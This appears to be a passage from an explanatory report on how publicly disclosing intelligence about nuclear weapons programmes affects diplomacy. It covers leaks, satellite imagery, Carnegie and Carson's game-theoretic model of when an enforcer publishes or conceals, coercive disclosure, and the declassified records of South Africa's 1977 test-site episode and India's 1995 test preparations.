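# Public disclosure of intelligence about weapons programmes and its effect on diplomacy

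## What disclosure is and why its effect is hard to measure

Public disclosure of intelligence about a weapons programme means publishing information that the state running the programme wanted to keep secret. Governments do this, and so do officials acting without permission, journalists, and researchers who buy satellite images. Most of what scholars know about the consequences comes from nuclear weapons. A nuclear programme takes years, often leaves traces that satellites can photograph, and breaks a rule that nearly every state has accepted.

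Once intelligence about a weapons programme becomes public, the state with the programme, its neighbours, and the powers that want to stop it have to decide whether to do anything differently. On 15 December 1995, The New York Times reported American suspicions that India was preparing a nuclear test. India held no test that winter. It held several in May 1998, having hidden the preparations far better, according to Burr (2013), who edited the declassified American documents on the episode. The dates fit three explanations. Publicity may have stopped a test in 1995, or India may only have learned from it to hide the next one. The publicity may also have made no difference, since on Burr's account Prime Minister Narasimha Rao had allowed the preparations without intending to test.

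### How a secret becomes public

The most visible route is official publication, in which a government presents intelligence under its own name. NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited centre that studies strategic communication, gives two well-known cases. Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, revealed Soviet missile preparations in Cuba in October 1962. Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, presented the UN Security Council in February 2003 with what he took to be evidence of Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. The Biden administration later published intelligence regularly and called the practice "strategic downgrades". The Strategist's *Presenting intelligence* quotes Jon Finer, then principal deputy national security adviser, describing it as an important tool of the administration's foreign policy.

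In a leak, someone inside government, usually unnamed, discloses information through the press. Leaks are authorised or unauthorised, depending on whether the leaker's superiors approved them. American officials used authorised leaks against South Korea's nuclear programme in the 1970s because they thought it unwise to criticise a Cold War ally openly. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson 2018), a study of when the United States revealed or hid other states' nuclear programmes, found newspaper stories from the time that cited "high-ranking Administration officials".

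Outsiders often cannot tell an authorised leak from an unauthorised one. In *The Leaky Leviathan*, Pozen (2013) argues that governments tolerate many of the leaks they condemn, partly because leakers are hard to punish and partly because powerful officials share an interest in keeping the culture permissive (summarised by the Federation of American Scientists, FAS 2013). If he is right, many leaks are only partly authorised. People in the target state may also guess wrong. In 1995 some Indian journalists and politicians were sure that Washington had planted the Times story, but Burr writes that the reporter had followed up a lead from a non-government expert.

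Non-government experts at universities, institutes and campaign groups also publish their own findings. They rely on open-source analysis, which draws inferences from material anyone can obtain, such as commercial satellite images and trade records. Lin-Greenberg's MIT lecture notes, *Emerging Technology + International Security* (2024), describe two roles for these experts. The first is verification, as when commercial images confirmed the September 2019 attack on Saudi oil facilities or contradicted President Trump's claims about North Korea. The second is revealing what no government has acknowledged, such as secret bases in Africa. Governments have tried to keep some control over commercial imagery through legislation and by buying exclusive rights to pictures, but this gets harder as the number of firms grows. Lin-Greenberg gives the example of Planet Labs, which has more than 200 satellites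 and can deliver an image in about three hours.

A government can also share intelligence privately with another government or an international body. This is not disclosure, because the government publishes nothing. One attraction of private sharing is that it limits the risk to sources and methods, meaning the agents, sensors and techniques behind the intelligence. Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that a suitably equipped international organisation can act on sensitive material while keeping it from wider circulation.

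Scholars draw the line between public disclosure and private sharing in different places. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson count a programme as publicised if Washington told other governments or international organisations about it, made official statements to the media, or authorised leaks. Much of what they call publicity is therefore private sharing. In the South Korean case, for example, American officials talked to reporters but also quietly consulted the countries that might supply nuclear equipment. A finding about "publicity" in this wide sense is weaker evidence about the effect of newspaper reports and press conferences than the word suggests.

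### The treaty, the inspectors and the satellites

Most of these programmes break a rule set by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which states began signing in 1968. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China), and its other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, but Carnegie and Carson still treat their programmes as violations because, they argue, governments came to regard the ban on new arsenals as universal. The treaty has no enforcement body of its own, so enforcement falls to states that can both detect and punish violations, usually the United States. This report calls such states enforcers.

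The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does the routine checking. Member governments report their nuclear activities, and inspectors visit the facilities those governments have declared. For decades this caught little. Carnegie and Carson cite research that found inspectors had never carried out a special inspection of a suspect site before 1991. At best, the system would have noticed the theft of declared nuclear fuel within six months. The agency gained stronger powers after the 1991 Gulf War, when the outside world discovered how far Iraq's secret nuclear programme had advanced. The reforms led to a new inspection agreement, the Additional Protocol, in 1997.

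Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, points out that international inspectors can enter a building and confirm or disprove an allegation because states accept them as legitimate. National intelligence agencies cannot do that, but they are better at finding the first signs of a hidden site. An investigation of a secret programme therefore depends on the two sharing information privately. Arms control agreements generally permit such sharing, but it remains controversial, and Acton sees risks in it for both sides.

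Many of those first signs come from reconnaissance satellites, which photograph test sites, reactors and missile bases from orbit. The pictures need a lot of interpretation. American analysts watching the Indian site in 1995 found their images "as clear as mud" and could not tell whether some cables had changed or the satellite had photographed them from a new angle.

A government that does not want to publish its suspicions can deliver a demarche. The State Department's *Foreign Affairs Manual* (2005) defines this as a formal statement of one government's position, views or wishes to an official of another government or an international organisation. A demarche can be a protest, a request or an attempt to get information.

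### Who hears the news, and what might change

The most obvious audience for a disclosure is the target, the state whose programme is exposed. It learns that others know about the programme, and often something about how they know. Governments sometimes publish intelligence to force the target to change its plans, which Riemer and Sobelman (2023) call coercive disclosure. Third states, such as the target's neighbours and rivals, may react by arming. According to a telegram drafted on the day of the 1995 leak, the State Department wanted China to urge restraint on Pakistan (State Department 1995). Allies of the discloser may agree to sanctions they had resisted, and the public may demand action or stop believing its leaders.

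These audiences can respond to the same facts in opposite ways. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and Britain repeatedly published intelligence about Russian troops and plans. *Public intelligence as a strategic tool* (2025) concludes that the releases failed to deter Moscow but helped to bring hesitant European governments, including Germany's, closer to the American and British position. Whether a researcher counts the releases as a success therefore depends on whether they measure deterrence or allied agreement.

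Studies of weapons programmes must also choose which outcomes to count. A halted test is easy to date, but it may only have been postponed. A new negotiation can last for years without affecting the programme. Sanctions are evidence of what the enforcer and its allies did, but not of whether the target changed course. Publicity may also lead to sanctions almost by default, because American laws of the 1970s tie them to nuclear violations. A public finding by Washington therefore raises the question of punishment whether or not the president wants to address it.

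The harmful outcomes are harder to observe. If the target responds by hiding its work better, outsiders may not notice for years, and an arms build-up in a neighbouring state takes long enough for other causes to contribute. *First an Inch, then a Mile* (Riemer 2022), a study of Israeli practice, lists deterrence and international legitimacy among the possible gains from disclosure, and lost sources, weakened deterrence and escalation among the dangers. A study that ends a few months after a disclosure tends to miss some of these harms.

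### Why cause is hard to establish

Private pressure usually runs at the same time as publicity, which can make their effects hard to separate, as in South Korea. American officials concluded in 1975 that Seoul was moving towards a bomb. They tied loans for its nuclear industry to ratification of the NPT and threatened to cut $225 million a year in military aid. The newspaper stories that Carnegie and Carson cite appeared in August 1975 and August 1976. South Korea suspended talks on a reprocessing plant, which would have extracted plutonium from used fuel, in January 1976, and suspended its weapons programme that December. South Korea relied on the United States for trade, credit and military protection, and the threats to those seem much more likely than the stories to have been the main cause. But each suspension also came a few months after a story, so the timing alone could suggest that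 exposure caused the retreat.

The Indian case has the same problem. The State Department telegram *Arrange Wisner-Varma Meeting on Testing Issue* (1995) shows that the department ordered a demarche on 10 December 1995, five days before the story appeared. The American ambassador then showed an Indian official a satellite photograph of the test site. India could have learned from that meeting, rather than from the story, what it needed to hide. There were also other reasons for restraint. ThePrint's *Pokhran anniversary*, an Indian commentary, attributes Rao's decision to fear of sanctions with an election less than six months away.

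Pressure and publicity are not fully separate causes, because a private warning may carry more weight when the target fears that public disclosure will follow. In that case the prospect of disclosure has an effect even though nothing is disclosed, and a comparison between exposed and unexposed programmes will not capture it.

Governments also choose which secrets to publish with the likely result in mind. In Carnegie and Carson's theory, an enforcer reveals a violation when it thinks it can make the target give way. It conceals the violation, a practice called strategic obfuscation, when the target will not give way and the news would push others to break the rule. If the theory is right, publicised programmes would already have been easier to stop before disclosure.

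A hypothetical example shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose publicity has no effect. Ten governments depend heavily on Washington, and nine of them abandon their programmes under private pressure. Ten others depend on it little, and only one of them gives up its programme. If Washington publishes what it knows about the dependent governments and keeps quiet about the others, 90% of the exposed programmes will end, compared with 10% of the hidden ones. The gap of 80 percentage points would wrongly appear to be the effect of publicity.

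The bias can also run the other way. If a government publishes only as a last resort, disclosure will look useless because it was tried only in the hardest cases. The warnings about Ukraine may be an example, since Moscow may already have decided to invade. There is therefore no standard correction for the bias, and adjusting for it requires knowing why a particular government published when it did.

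Governments also choose what to include in each disclosure, so the public sees a sample picked for its effect. In 1962 the Kennedy administration showed the world photographs from U-2 spy planes but kept quiet about Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer who was supplying secrets to Washington and London, as War on the Rocks' *Intelligence Disclosures in the Ukraine Crisis and Beyond* recounts. American agencies now routinely make this kind of selection using a tearline, which National Intelligence University (2024) describes as a portion of a report that officials have approved for disclosure and that still protects the sources behind it. Some governments even gather intelligence specifically to influence foreign audiences, according to Dylan and Maguire (2022) in *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War*.

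Finally, successful concealment leaves no public record. If an enforcer finds a programme and keeps it secret, the case is missing from any list a scholar compiles from newspapers and speeches. Almost nobody would hear about a government that considered a weapon but dropped the idea because it feared exposure, though such cases might be publicity's greatest success. A target that responds to exposure by hiding its work well also disappears from view.

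### Which evidence helps with which problem

Declassified records help most with the problem of missing cases. Carnegie and Carson could identify programmes that Washington had chosen to hide, including Israel's, only because internal American documents had since become available. They also show private pressure that public accounts omit. Talking points in the State Department's *Additional Testimony and Q's and A's for Congressional Briefing* (1995) describe an effort, under way on the day of the leak, to get allies to urge India not to test. Records also give officials' reasons for publishing intelligence or keeping it secret, which bears on the problem that governments choose what to disclose.

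Archives are also incomplete. For the Indian episode, American reviewers withheld more than 20 documents entirely, and another 29 were still with other agencies when Burr published his collection. Carnegie and Carson had to leave out Yugoslavia because key American documents remained classified. The released files are mostly American and mostly decades old, and they describe what American officials believed about the target's motives, which may have been wrong.

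Governments choose whether to disclose intelligence, so simply comparing cases with and without disclosure can mislead. Formal theory, which uses mathematical models of how governments act on what they know and expect, helps with this problem. Researchers can use a model to work out when a government would rather publish than conceal, and so in which direction the comparison is likely to mislead, although they cannot use it to establish what happened in any real case.

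Researchers comparing many programmes can limit the comparison to similar cases, such as targets that Washington thought it could influence. But the samples are small, and Carnegie and Carson have only 13 cases. Their study also explains why the United States revealed or hid intelligence, and was not designed to measure the effects of revealing it.

Governments do not choose the subject or timing of discoveries by non-government experts, so these discoveries also help avoid the problem of official selection. They are still not random, because analysts look hardest at countries already under suspicion, and an official may have told them where to look. Reports of official campaigns do less to avoid the selection problem, but they often describe a series of dated releases, so a researcher can check whether the target or the allies changed position after each one, though private diplomacy may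 still explain any change.

Only survey experiments remove both private pressure and official choice, because researchers invent the crisis and control who reads what. Lin-Greenberg ran two with 2,067 American respondents in January 2020. In one, a president announced that a rival was speeding up its nuclear programme, and the satellite images that confirmed or contradicted him came from the CIA, Planet Labs or the Brookings Institution, a think tank. A researcher can then compare the groups' answers to see how the images and their source affected opinion. This method works for the public, but no one can use it on the cabinet of a state with a secret weapons programme.

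## Theories of when publicity restrains and when it provokes

Most scholars of international rules have assumed that exposing a violation strengthens the rule. Carnegie and Carson, who think this holds only under certain conditions, describe several lines of research behind the assumption. Studies of norms emphasise shame. When campaigners and governments publicise a breach, pressure at home and abroad can push the offender to comply again, and research on human rights has typically found that public condemnation has this effect. Some scholars add that condemnation can also provoke a backlash in the offending country.

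Publicity may also help governments agree on sanctions, because they have all seen the same evidence. It can reassure states that keep the rule, too. The political scientist Robert Keohane argued in 1984 that governments hesitate to cooperate because they fear keeping an agreement while their partner breaks it. A government that expects to hear about any cheating has less to fear, so monitoring can support a rule even when inspectors find nothing.

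The reassurance argument applies best to states that distrust each other and would otherwise break the rule. Some third states would have kept complying if they had heard nothing, and a report that another state has cheated mainly gives them a reason to reconsider complying.

### How news of a violation can spread violations

Carnegie and Carson describe two ways in which exposing one state's violation can lead others to break the same rule. One is the threat mechanism, in which a third state arms because disclosure reveals a danger to it. The danger depends heavily on who has the weapon and where, so a rival's programme across the border is far more alarming than the same programme on another continent. The mechanism hardly applies to some rules. A government that jails its critics does little harm to its neighbour's security, so exposing the arrests gives the neighbour no reason to make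 its own.

In the pessimism mechanism, a third state obeys the rule less because disclosure shows that others break it, even if their violations pose no danger to that state. Suppose a friendly country in a distant region turns out to have a secret bomb programme. A government that hears the news is no less safe than before, but it may conclude that fewer states care about the rule than it had thought, and that a programme of its own would do less harm to its reputation.

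The idea comes from sociology, where Wilbert Moore and Melvin Tumin argued in 1949 that knowledge of violations may harm a system of norms more than the violations themselves. People who cannot see others breaking a rule tend to overestimate how widely it is respected, and they comply partly because they expect to stand out if they do not. Later researchers found similar patterns in settings including tax compliance and juvenile gangs. Among states, Carnegie and Carson expect disclosure of violations to harm a rule most while the rule is new. They expect no such effect if governments already assume that cheating is common, because those governments learn nothing new from the disclosure.

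A neighbour's weapons programme both frightens other governments and sets an example for them, so it is often hard to say whether fear or example influenced a particular government. Either is a reason for an enforcer to be cautious about publishing intelligence on the programme.

### The enforcer's decision as a game

Carnegie and Carson built a game-theoretic model to work out when an enforcer should publish intelligence. The model has three countries: an enforcer E, a potential violator A, and an onlooker B.

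1. Chance decides how much A would gain from a weapon. The gain is small with probability p and large with probability 1 − p.
2. A decides whether to violate the rule.
3. If A violates, chance decides how hard E can punish it: severely with probability q, mildly with probability 1 − q.
4. E publishes the violation or conceals it.
5. If E publishes, A either gives up its programme, in which case E forgives it, or persists and takes the punishment.
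6. B decides whether to violate the rule too.

E knows whether A has broken the rule, how much A gains from the weapon, and how hard E can punish A. B knows only the probabilities unless E publishes, in which case B learns what A did and how much A gains. If E publishes nothing, B cannot tell whether A has kept the rule or E is hiding a violation. A knows its own gain but has to start its programme before it learns how severe the punishment would be.

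All three states value the rule. For A and B, its value is Ω(1) if one of the two potential violators complies and Ω(2) if both do. Θ(1) and Θ(2) are the corresponding values for E. If neither complies, the value is zero. A state that acquires a weapon gains b, plus a further d in security if the other state has also armed, because it can then defend itself. The punishment lowers A's payoff by e. Concealment lowers E's payoff by a small amount s, since the secret may come out later and bring criticism. The values of b, e and Ω can differ between states.

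| What happens | A receives | B receives | E receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complies, at once or after publication; B complies | Ω(2) | Ω(2) | Θ(2) |
| A complies, at once or after publication; B violates | Ω(1) | Ω(1) + b | Θ(1) |
| E publishes, A persists, B complies | Ω(1) + b − e | Ω(1) | Θ(1) |
| E publishes, A persists, B violates | d + b − e | d + b | 0 |
| E conceals, B complies | Ω(1) + b | Ω(1) | Θ(1) − s |
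| E conceals, B violates | d + b | d + b | −s |

Solving such a game starts with the last move, which is B's. If B knows that A has no weapon, it gets Ω(2) from complying and Ω(1) + b from arming. Carnegie and Carson assume that each complying state adds the same value, so Ω(2) is twice Ω(1), and B complies as long as Ω(1) is larger than b. If B knows that A is armed, it gets Ω(1) from complying and d + b from arming. An onlooker that wants a weapon badly enough (b above Ω(1)) therefore arms regardless of what A does, and one that values the rule highly enough (Ω(1) above d + b) never arms. An onlooker between these limits arms if it knows that A is armed and complies if it knows that A is not.

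The preceding step is A's choice after E has published. If B will copy A's choice, A receives Ω(2) for giving up and d + b − e for persisting. A persists when it has a lot to gain and E can punish it only mildly.

E can foresee all this. If A will give way, E publishes and gets its best result, Θ(2), because B then has no reason to arm. If A will persist but B would comply anyway, E still publishes, because publishing yields Θ(1) and concealing yields slightly less. E conceals only if A will persist and B would copy it, because publishing then yields nothing and concealing yields Θ(1) − s.

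| | A will give way | A will persist |
|---|---|---|
| B would comply regardless | Publish | Publish |
| B would violate on learning of it | Publish | Conceal |

Concealment also requires B to comply when E says nothing. In an invented example, B values each complying state, including itself, at 6, gains 5 from a weapon, and gains 2 more in security from matching an armed A. If A is unarmed, complying is worth 12 to B and arming is worth 11. If A is armed, complying is worth 6 and arming is worth 7. B loses 1 by guessing wrong in either direction, so when E says nothing, B will comply only if it thinks the chance that A has a hidden programme is below one half.

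Concealment therefore depends on B's uncertainty. In their online appendix, Carnegie and Carson also solve the game without this uncertainty, and E never conceals anything. B can infer from the payoffs what A must have done, so hiding the evidence would hurt E without deceiving anyone.

Even with uncertainty, the same payoffs can produce two outcomes. If B trusts E's silence, E hides the programmes it cannot stop. If B takes silence as a sign of a hidden programme, it arms whenever it hears nothing, and E may as well publish everything. Carnegie and Carson leave this distrustful outcome out of their empirical work, partly because in it, oddly, A sometimes starts a programme only so that B can watch A give it up. Real states, they note, can prove their good behaviour more easily by letting inspectors in.

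### A worked example

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose E values each complying state at 10 and concealment costs it 1.

If A will persist and B would follow, publishing leaves no state in compliance and yields 0. Concealing keeps B in compliance and yields 10 − 1 = 9, so E should conceal. If A will give way, publishing yields 20, far more than the 9 from concealing. If A will persist but B complies regardless, publishing yields 10 and concealing yields 9, so by publishing E gains only the 1 it would have lost by concealing.

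Officials seldom know whether a target will give way. Carnegie and Carson do not include this uncertainty in their model, but the example can include it. Suppose B will copy A, and let x be E's estimate of the chance that A gives way. Publishing is then worth 20x on average, and concealing is still worth 9, so E should publish if x is greater than 0.45.

The threshold depends on the other numbers. If E thinks there is only an even chance that B would follow an armed A, publishing is less dangerous, and E should do it whenever x is above about 0.27. Adding onlookers raises the threshold. Carnegie and Carson write that this would leave the intuition the same, and it does, but it greatly changes the amount at stake. With three onlookers that would all follow A, concealing is worth 29 and publishing is worth 40x, so E needs to be at least 72.5% sure that A will give way. A mistaken guess about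 the target does far more harm in a region with several anxious neighbours than in one with a single anxious neighbour.

Private pressure changes the calculation even more. In the model, E can press A only by publishing, and if E conceals A's programme, A keeps it without penalty. Governments can also threaten a target privately, as the United States did with South Korea. In the example, suppose E conceals the programme and threatens A privately, and this works as often as publishing would. E then gets 19 if A gives way and 9 if it does not. Publishing is better only if the chance that A gives way is above 90%. So in most cases where B might arm, an enforcer needs reason to think that publicity will move the target when private threats would not. The model's conclusion that E should publish whenever A will yield holds only where A yields because of the publication.

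### When a leaker or a private expert publishes

The analysis so far assumes that E decides whether to publish, but a leaker or a non-government expert may publish first. In the worked example, a leak does little harm if A was going to give way under E's punishment or B was going to comply anyway, because E would have published in those cases too. A leak does harm when A will persist and B will copy A. E then ends up with 0 instead of 9, or with −1 if it had already borne the burden of concealment.

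An outsider also cannot punish A. In the model, punishment follows automatically if A persists after publication, but after a real leak the enforcer still has to decide whether to act. If the enforcer does nothing, A has no reason to back down, but B has still learned of the danger.

The closest thing to a leak in Carnegie and Carson's appendix is a version of the game in which E has to report every violation. B can then trust that silence means nothing has happened, and no onlooker arms out of suspicion. An occasional leak exposes violations that E would have hidden, but it gives compliant states little of the reassurance that systematic reporting would, because B cannot conclude much from the absence of a story. A leaker may have no access to the relevant files, and a private expert may be looking at the wrong country.

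The possibility of a leak should also affect E's initial decision. Suppose, in the case with one onlooker that copies A, that there is a 50% chance that someone else reveals the programme after E conceals it, with the same effect on A and B as if E had published. The threshold then falls from 0.45 to 0.40. If the chance of a leak is 90%, E should publish however unlikely A is to give way, because concealment has almost no benefit. Carnegie and Carson expect unauthorised leaks and social media to make concealment harder.

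Concealment also does harm in the longer run. An onlooker that knows E sometimes hides violations has reason to suspect one even where none exists, and may arm against an innocent neighbour. E would like to promise that it will always report violations, but the promise is not believable because E will want to break it as soon as it finds a programme that it cannot stop and that others would copy.

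In the appendix, Carnegie and Carson sketch what might happen if the game lasted many rounds. B gets bits of information from sources other than E and grows more certain that A has a secret programme. Eventually E's silence no longer reassures B, B arms, and E has nothing left to gain by hiding what it knows. They argue this informally and do not prove it. If they are right, concealment delays B's reaction and uses up the enforcer's credibility.

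B may also object to concealment. With the numbers used earlier, B receives 6 if it does not know that its neighbour A is armed, when it could have received 7 by arming too. Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that the states that care most about defending themselves may prefer to know everything. Concealment protects the rule and benefits the enforcer that values it, but it harms the state that needed the warning.

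### Where the assumptions matter

Carnegie and Carson describe two mechanisms, but in their equations only the threat mechanism, represented by d, can make B copy A. They assume that each complying state adds the same value, and they concede in an appendix footnote that this removes the effect of other states' violations on a state's willingness to comply, which is the pessimism mechanism.

If d is 0, so that A's weapon poses no danger, B gets 6 for complying and 5 for arming, so it complies even when it knows that A has cheated. The model can produce pessimism only if the rule is worth disproportionately more when everyone keeps it. Suppose B still values full compliance at 12, but values compliance by only one state at 4. If A complies, B gets 12 for complying and 9 for arming, so it complies. If A cheats, B gets 4 for complying and 5 for arming, so it arms, although nobody has threatened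 it. The appendix makes this kind of assumption at one point, but returns to equal values to solve the main game.

The case for pessimism about publicity rests on the sociology and on what officials believed. A 1975 CIA study, quoted by Carnegie and Carson, recommended delaying the public debut of new nuclear states to reduce the momentum of change. The study argued that as long as these states' nuclear status stayed ambiguous, other governments would be reacting to a suspicion rather than a demonstrated fact. This shows that some American analysts thought this way, but it is weaker evidence that foreign governments would have behaved as those analysts feared.

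The result also depends on E preferring one violation to two, as most enforcers probably do. But an enforcer that would welcome an armed B, perhaps because B is an ally and A an enemy, has much less reason to conceal A's programme.

The model also assumes that E cannot lie. E can publish only if a violation has occurred and it has evidence, so B believes what it hears. Carnegie and Carson say they could relax this assumption without changing the basic results. That seems right if B can check the claim. If B cannot check it, true and false accusations against a rival look much the same, and B may discount both unless E shows how it knows.

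### The price of being believed

A state that reveals how it learned about a weapons programme can lose its source. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson describe a "disclosure dilemma" between "incrimination benefits", the political gains from proving that another state broke a rule, and "adaptation costs", the harm done when the target learns about sources and methods and changes its behaviour. A target that reads a transcript of its own telephone calls will change how it communicates. If the information came from a person, the target may expel, imprison or kill them.

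In the best-known case of a government harming its intelligence collection by disclosing what it had found, the United States released photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. The photographs helped to unite domestic and foreign opinion behind Kennedy. But a CIA memorandum from March 1963 said the agencies had revealed so much of their work that "the Soviets will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". In another memorandum that month, the agency's director concluded that the disclosures had damaged American intelligence collection.

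Governments that withhold evidence to protect their sources risk not being believed. In a June 2019 article for The Washington Post, Carnegie and Carson contrasted two American accusations. The Defense Intelligence Agency asserted that Russia had carried out nuclear tests that produced a yield, but it released no evidence, and Moscow dismissed the claim as groundless. The US military released a video that appeared to show an Iranian vessel removing an unexploded mine from a tanker, but even some allies questioned what the footage showed. So releasing some evidence does not guarantee that others will believe an accusation, particularly when the government making it has a poor record. Carnegie and Carson mention the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 as one reason for doubt.

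Keeping quiet can also do political damage at home. Before the 1960 election, many Americans feared that the Soviet Union led the United States in missiles. President Eisenhower had U-2 photographs showing that it did not, but he kept them secret and the fear persisted.

The dilemma is less severe in some cases. Carnegie and Carson point out that disclosure does little damage to intelligence gathering if the target cannot adapt. For example, a government may learn that a satellite is watching its nuclear plant but lack the money to move the plant underground. Disclosure also does little damage if the target already knows about the method or is about to learn of it from a leak.

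Suppose that, in the worked example, publishing lowers E's payoff by 3 because E loses sources. If A might give way and B would copy A, E should now publish only if the chance that A gives way is above 0.60. The loss also changes E's choice when A will persist and B will comply regardless. E publishes in this case in the original model, but now it gets 7 from publishing and 9 from concealing, so it conceals even though it does not fear that other states will arm.

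A government's silence can be hard to interpret because different motives can produce it. In 1978, American officials found clear signs that Pakistan had misled them about its nuclear programme. According to *Secrets in Global Governance*, they recognised that publicity would help to organise a joint response but still withheld the information. Carnegie and Carson present the episode there as an example of a government protecting sensitive intelligence, while in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* they treat the concealment as consistent with the fear that other states would follow Pakistan's example. Both motives may have been at work. An observer would need internal records to tell them apart, and even there officials may have given the more respectable reason.

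The usual alternative to public disclosure is to share intelligence privately with an international body. Carnegie and Carson compare this body to a bank vault, whereas such bodies are usually described as conveyor belts for information. Private sharing also avoids alarming third states, but it does not help win over a sceptical public, and the government with the intelligence still decides which violations the body hears about.

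### Publication as a threat

In the Carnegie and Carson model, publication hurts the exposed state only because punishment follows. Riemer and Sobelman (2019), two veterans of Israeli military intelligence, argue in the War on the Rocks essay *Coercive Disclosure* that publication can itself be a threat. A state that publishes a rival's secret plans shows that it has penetrated the rival's secrecy. If it has a record of striking first, the rival may read the disclosure as notice of an attack, even without an explicit warning. Riemer and Sobelman call this an "informational threat". Their example is the maps that Israel began releasing in 2010, which showed Hezbollah positions in southern Lebanon that were potential targets for the Israeli air force.

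Disclosure narrows the target's options because many plans work only while they stay secret. Once a site is public, the target has to move it, defend it, or accept that an enemy can hit it. The discloser can also release material in stages, increasing the pressure until the target changes its behaviour. Riemer and Sobelman think armed groups are especially vulnerable because they depend on secrecy to survive, and repeated exposure can make their members distrust one another.

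When a target abandons an exposed site and builds a new one, Riemer and Sobelman count the disruption as at least a short-term achievement. This view is in tension with the sources-and-methods dilemma, because the same move can be a loss for an intelligence agency, which now has to find the new site. Whether exposure is a net gain depends on whether the agency still has sources inside the programme and on how long the target needs to rebuild. Israel faced this question after it exposed Hezbollah's missile workshops in 2018.

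The other purpose of coercive disclosure is to involve more people. Riemer and Sobelman argue that a target can dismiss a private warning fairly easily because nobody else knows about it. A public disclosure also reaches the discloser's own citizens, foreign governments and the target's patrons. For instance, Israeli disclosures about armed groups in southern Syria were partly meant for Russia. Moscow had promised to keep Iranian forces and Hezbollah away from the border, and publicity gave it a reason to do so.

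Riemer and Sobelman treat onlookers as possible sources of pressure on the target, while Carnegie and Carson treat them as states that might arm. The same disclosure can have both effects, since a patron or trading partner can press the target and a frightened rival with the technical means to build a weapon may build one. A government considering publication therefore has to ask which kind of onlooker is more numerous. Riemer and Sobelman pay little attention to the rivals, perhaps because their main cases involve armed groups and a murder, to which nobody was likely to respond by starting a nuclear programme.

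*Coercive Disclosure* (Riemer and Sobelman, 2023) concludes that coercive disclosure can fail, or succeed only partly, against an opponent that is determined or can withstand public and international pressure. These conditions fit the earlier model quite well. A determined opponent has a large gain b from its weapon, and one that withstands pressure suffers only a small cost e when others turn against it. In either case, A continues with the weapon after publication, and the discloser has sacrificed its sources for little benefit.

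In their earlier essay, Riemer and Sobelman judged that disclosure was often insufficient by itself and more promising when combined with credible threats and military force, but they admitted that the conditions for success were not fully clear. One difficulty is that a target's determination is hard to observe in advance. If a researcher calls a target determined only after it has ignored a disclosure, the theory can explain any failure afterwards without being able to predict it. A fair test would need signs of determination from before the disclosure, such as how much the target had spent on the programme or what sanctions it had accepted to keep it.

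## What declassified records show about South Africa in 1977 and India in 1995

Government files partly reduce that difficulty, because officials recorded how determined they thought a target was before they knew what it would do. Enough of these files are now public to follow two episodes almost day by day. In August 1977 the Soviet Union warned Western governments, and then said publicly, that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. In December 1995 American officials were privately pressing India not to test when The New York Times reported their suspicions. Neither country tested at the time, and both later had nuclear weapons.

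### Moscow reports a test site

South Africa had not joined the NPT, and its nuclear work was already causing friction with Washington. In 1974 it began commissioning a pilot plant to enrich uranium, which can yield material for bombs. Rabinowitz recounts in *Interview with former South African Foreign Minister R.F. “Pik” Botha* that Pretoria refused to accept IAEA safeguards, which involve inspection and accounting, at the plant. The following year, pressure from Congress stopped American fuel shipments to a South African research reactor. This history made the later Soviet accusation easy to believe.

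Soviet satellites passed over the site on 3 and 4 July 1977, and an American satellite first photographed it on 4 July, according to Bidgood and Potter's *Cold War Lessons for Contemporary U.S.-Russian Nonproliferation Cooperation*. Bidgood and Potter could not establish when American analysts studied the pictures. On 6 August Moscow passed President Carter a message from Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader. Brezhnev asked the United States and other governments for "energetic efforts" to stop a new nuclear state from emerging, according to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023). Soviet diplomats took the same warning to Britain, France and West Germany.

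TASS, the Soviet news agency, published the accusation on 8 August, so Washington had only two days to deal with the matter privately. London had hardly any time, because Brezhnev's letter to the British prime minister is dated the same day, according to History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR*. TASS also accused the United States, Israel and NATO countries of helping South Africa build the weapon. A United Nations conference against apartheid was due to open in Lagos on 22 August, and British officials remarked on the timing in a file summarised in Nonproarchive's *Pages 28-31 from FCO 452131* (2023).

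The Carter administration did not know whether the Soviet charge was true. On the day of the TASS report, Warren Christopher, the acting Secretary of State, told Carter that "we have no evidence" of a test site in the Kalahari or anywhere else in South Africa (Christopher (1977), in *South African Nuclear Development*). American satellites had photographed the site five weeks earlier, but perhaps nobody had examined the pictures or the result had not reached the State Department. Two days after the TASS report, Christopher drafted a reply to Brezhnev, *Response to Soviet Message on South Africa* (1977), that requested the site's coordinates, size and layout, apparently because the Americans did not know where to look.

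On 13 August, within a week of Brezhnev's message, the State Department official Philip Farley reported that South Africa had probably built an underground test facility, though he could not say whether a test was imminent (Farley (1977), in *The South African Nuclear Test Issue*). The next day Secretary of State Cyrus Vance wrote to the French foreign minister that American technical intelligence confirmed the facility's existence (State Department (1977), *The South African Nuclear Test Issue*). The US government initially kept this confirmation secret, so the public had only a Soviet accusation and South African denials to go on.

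### From an inspection to a promise

Farley proposed steps that would take only a few days. The American ambassador in Pretoria would deliver a demarche on 15 August. The United States would then invite France to join it in requesting an immediate inspection of the site. France was the main supplier of equipment for South Africa's nuclear power programme, and Farley expected its participation to carry great weight. If South Africa refused, the United States would end all nuclear cooperation and consider other measures.

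Farley thought South Africa was very unlikely to let inspectors see a real test site. If it did, the United States would insist that it dismantle the facility, promise never to test, accept safeguards everywhere and join the NPT. He was also willing to let South Africa dismantle the site without admitting what it was for, if it met similar conditions.

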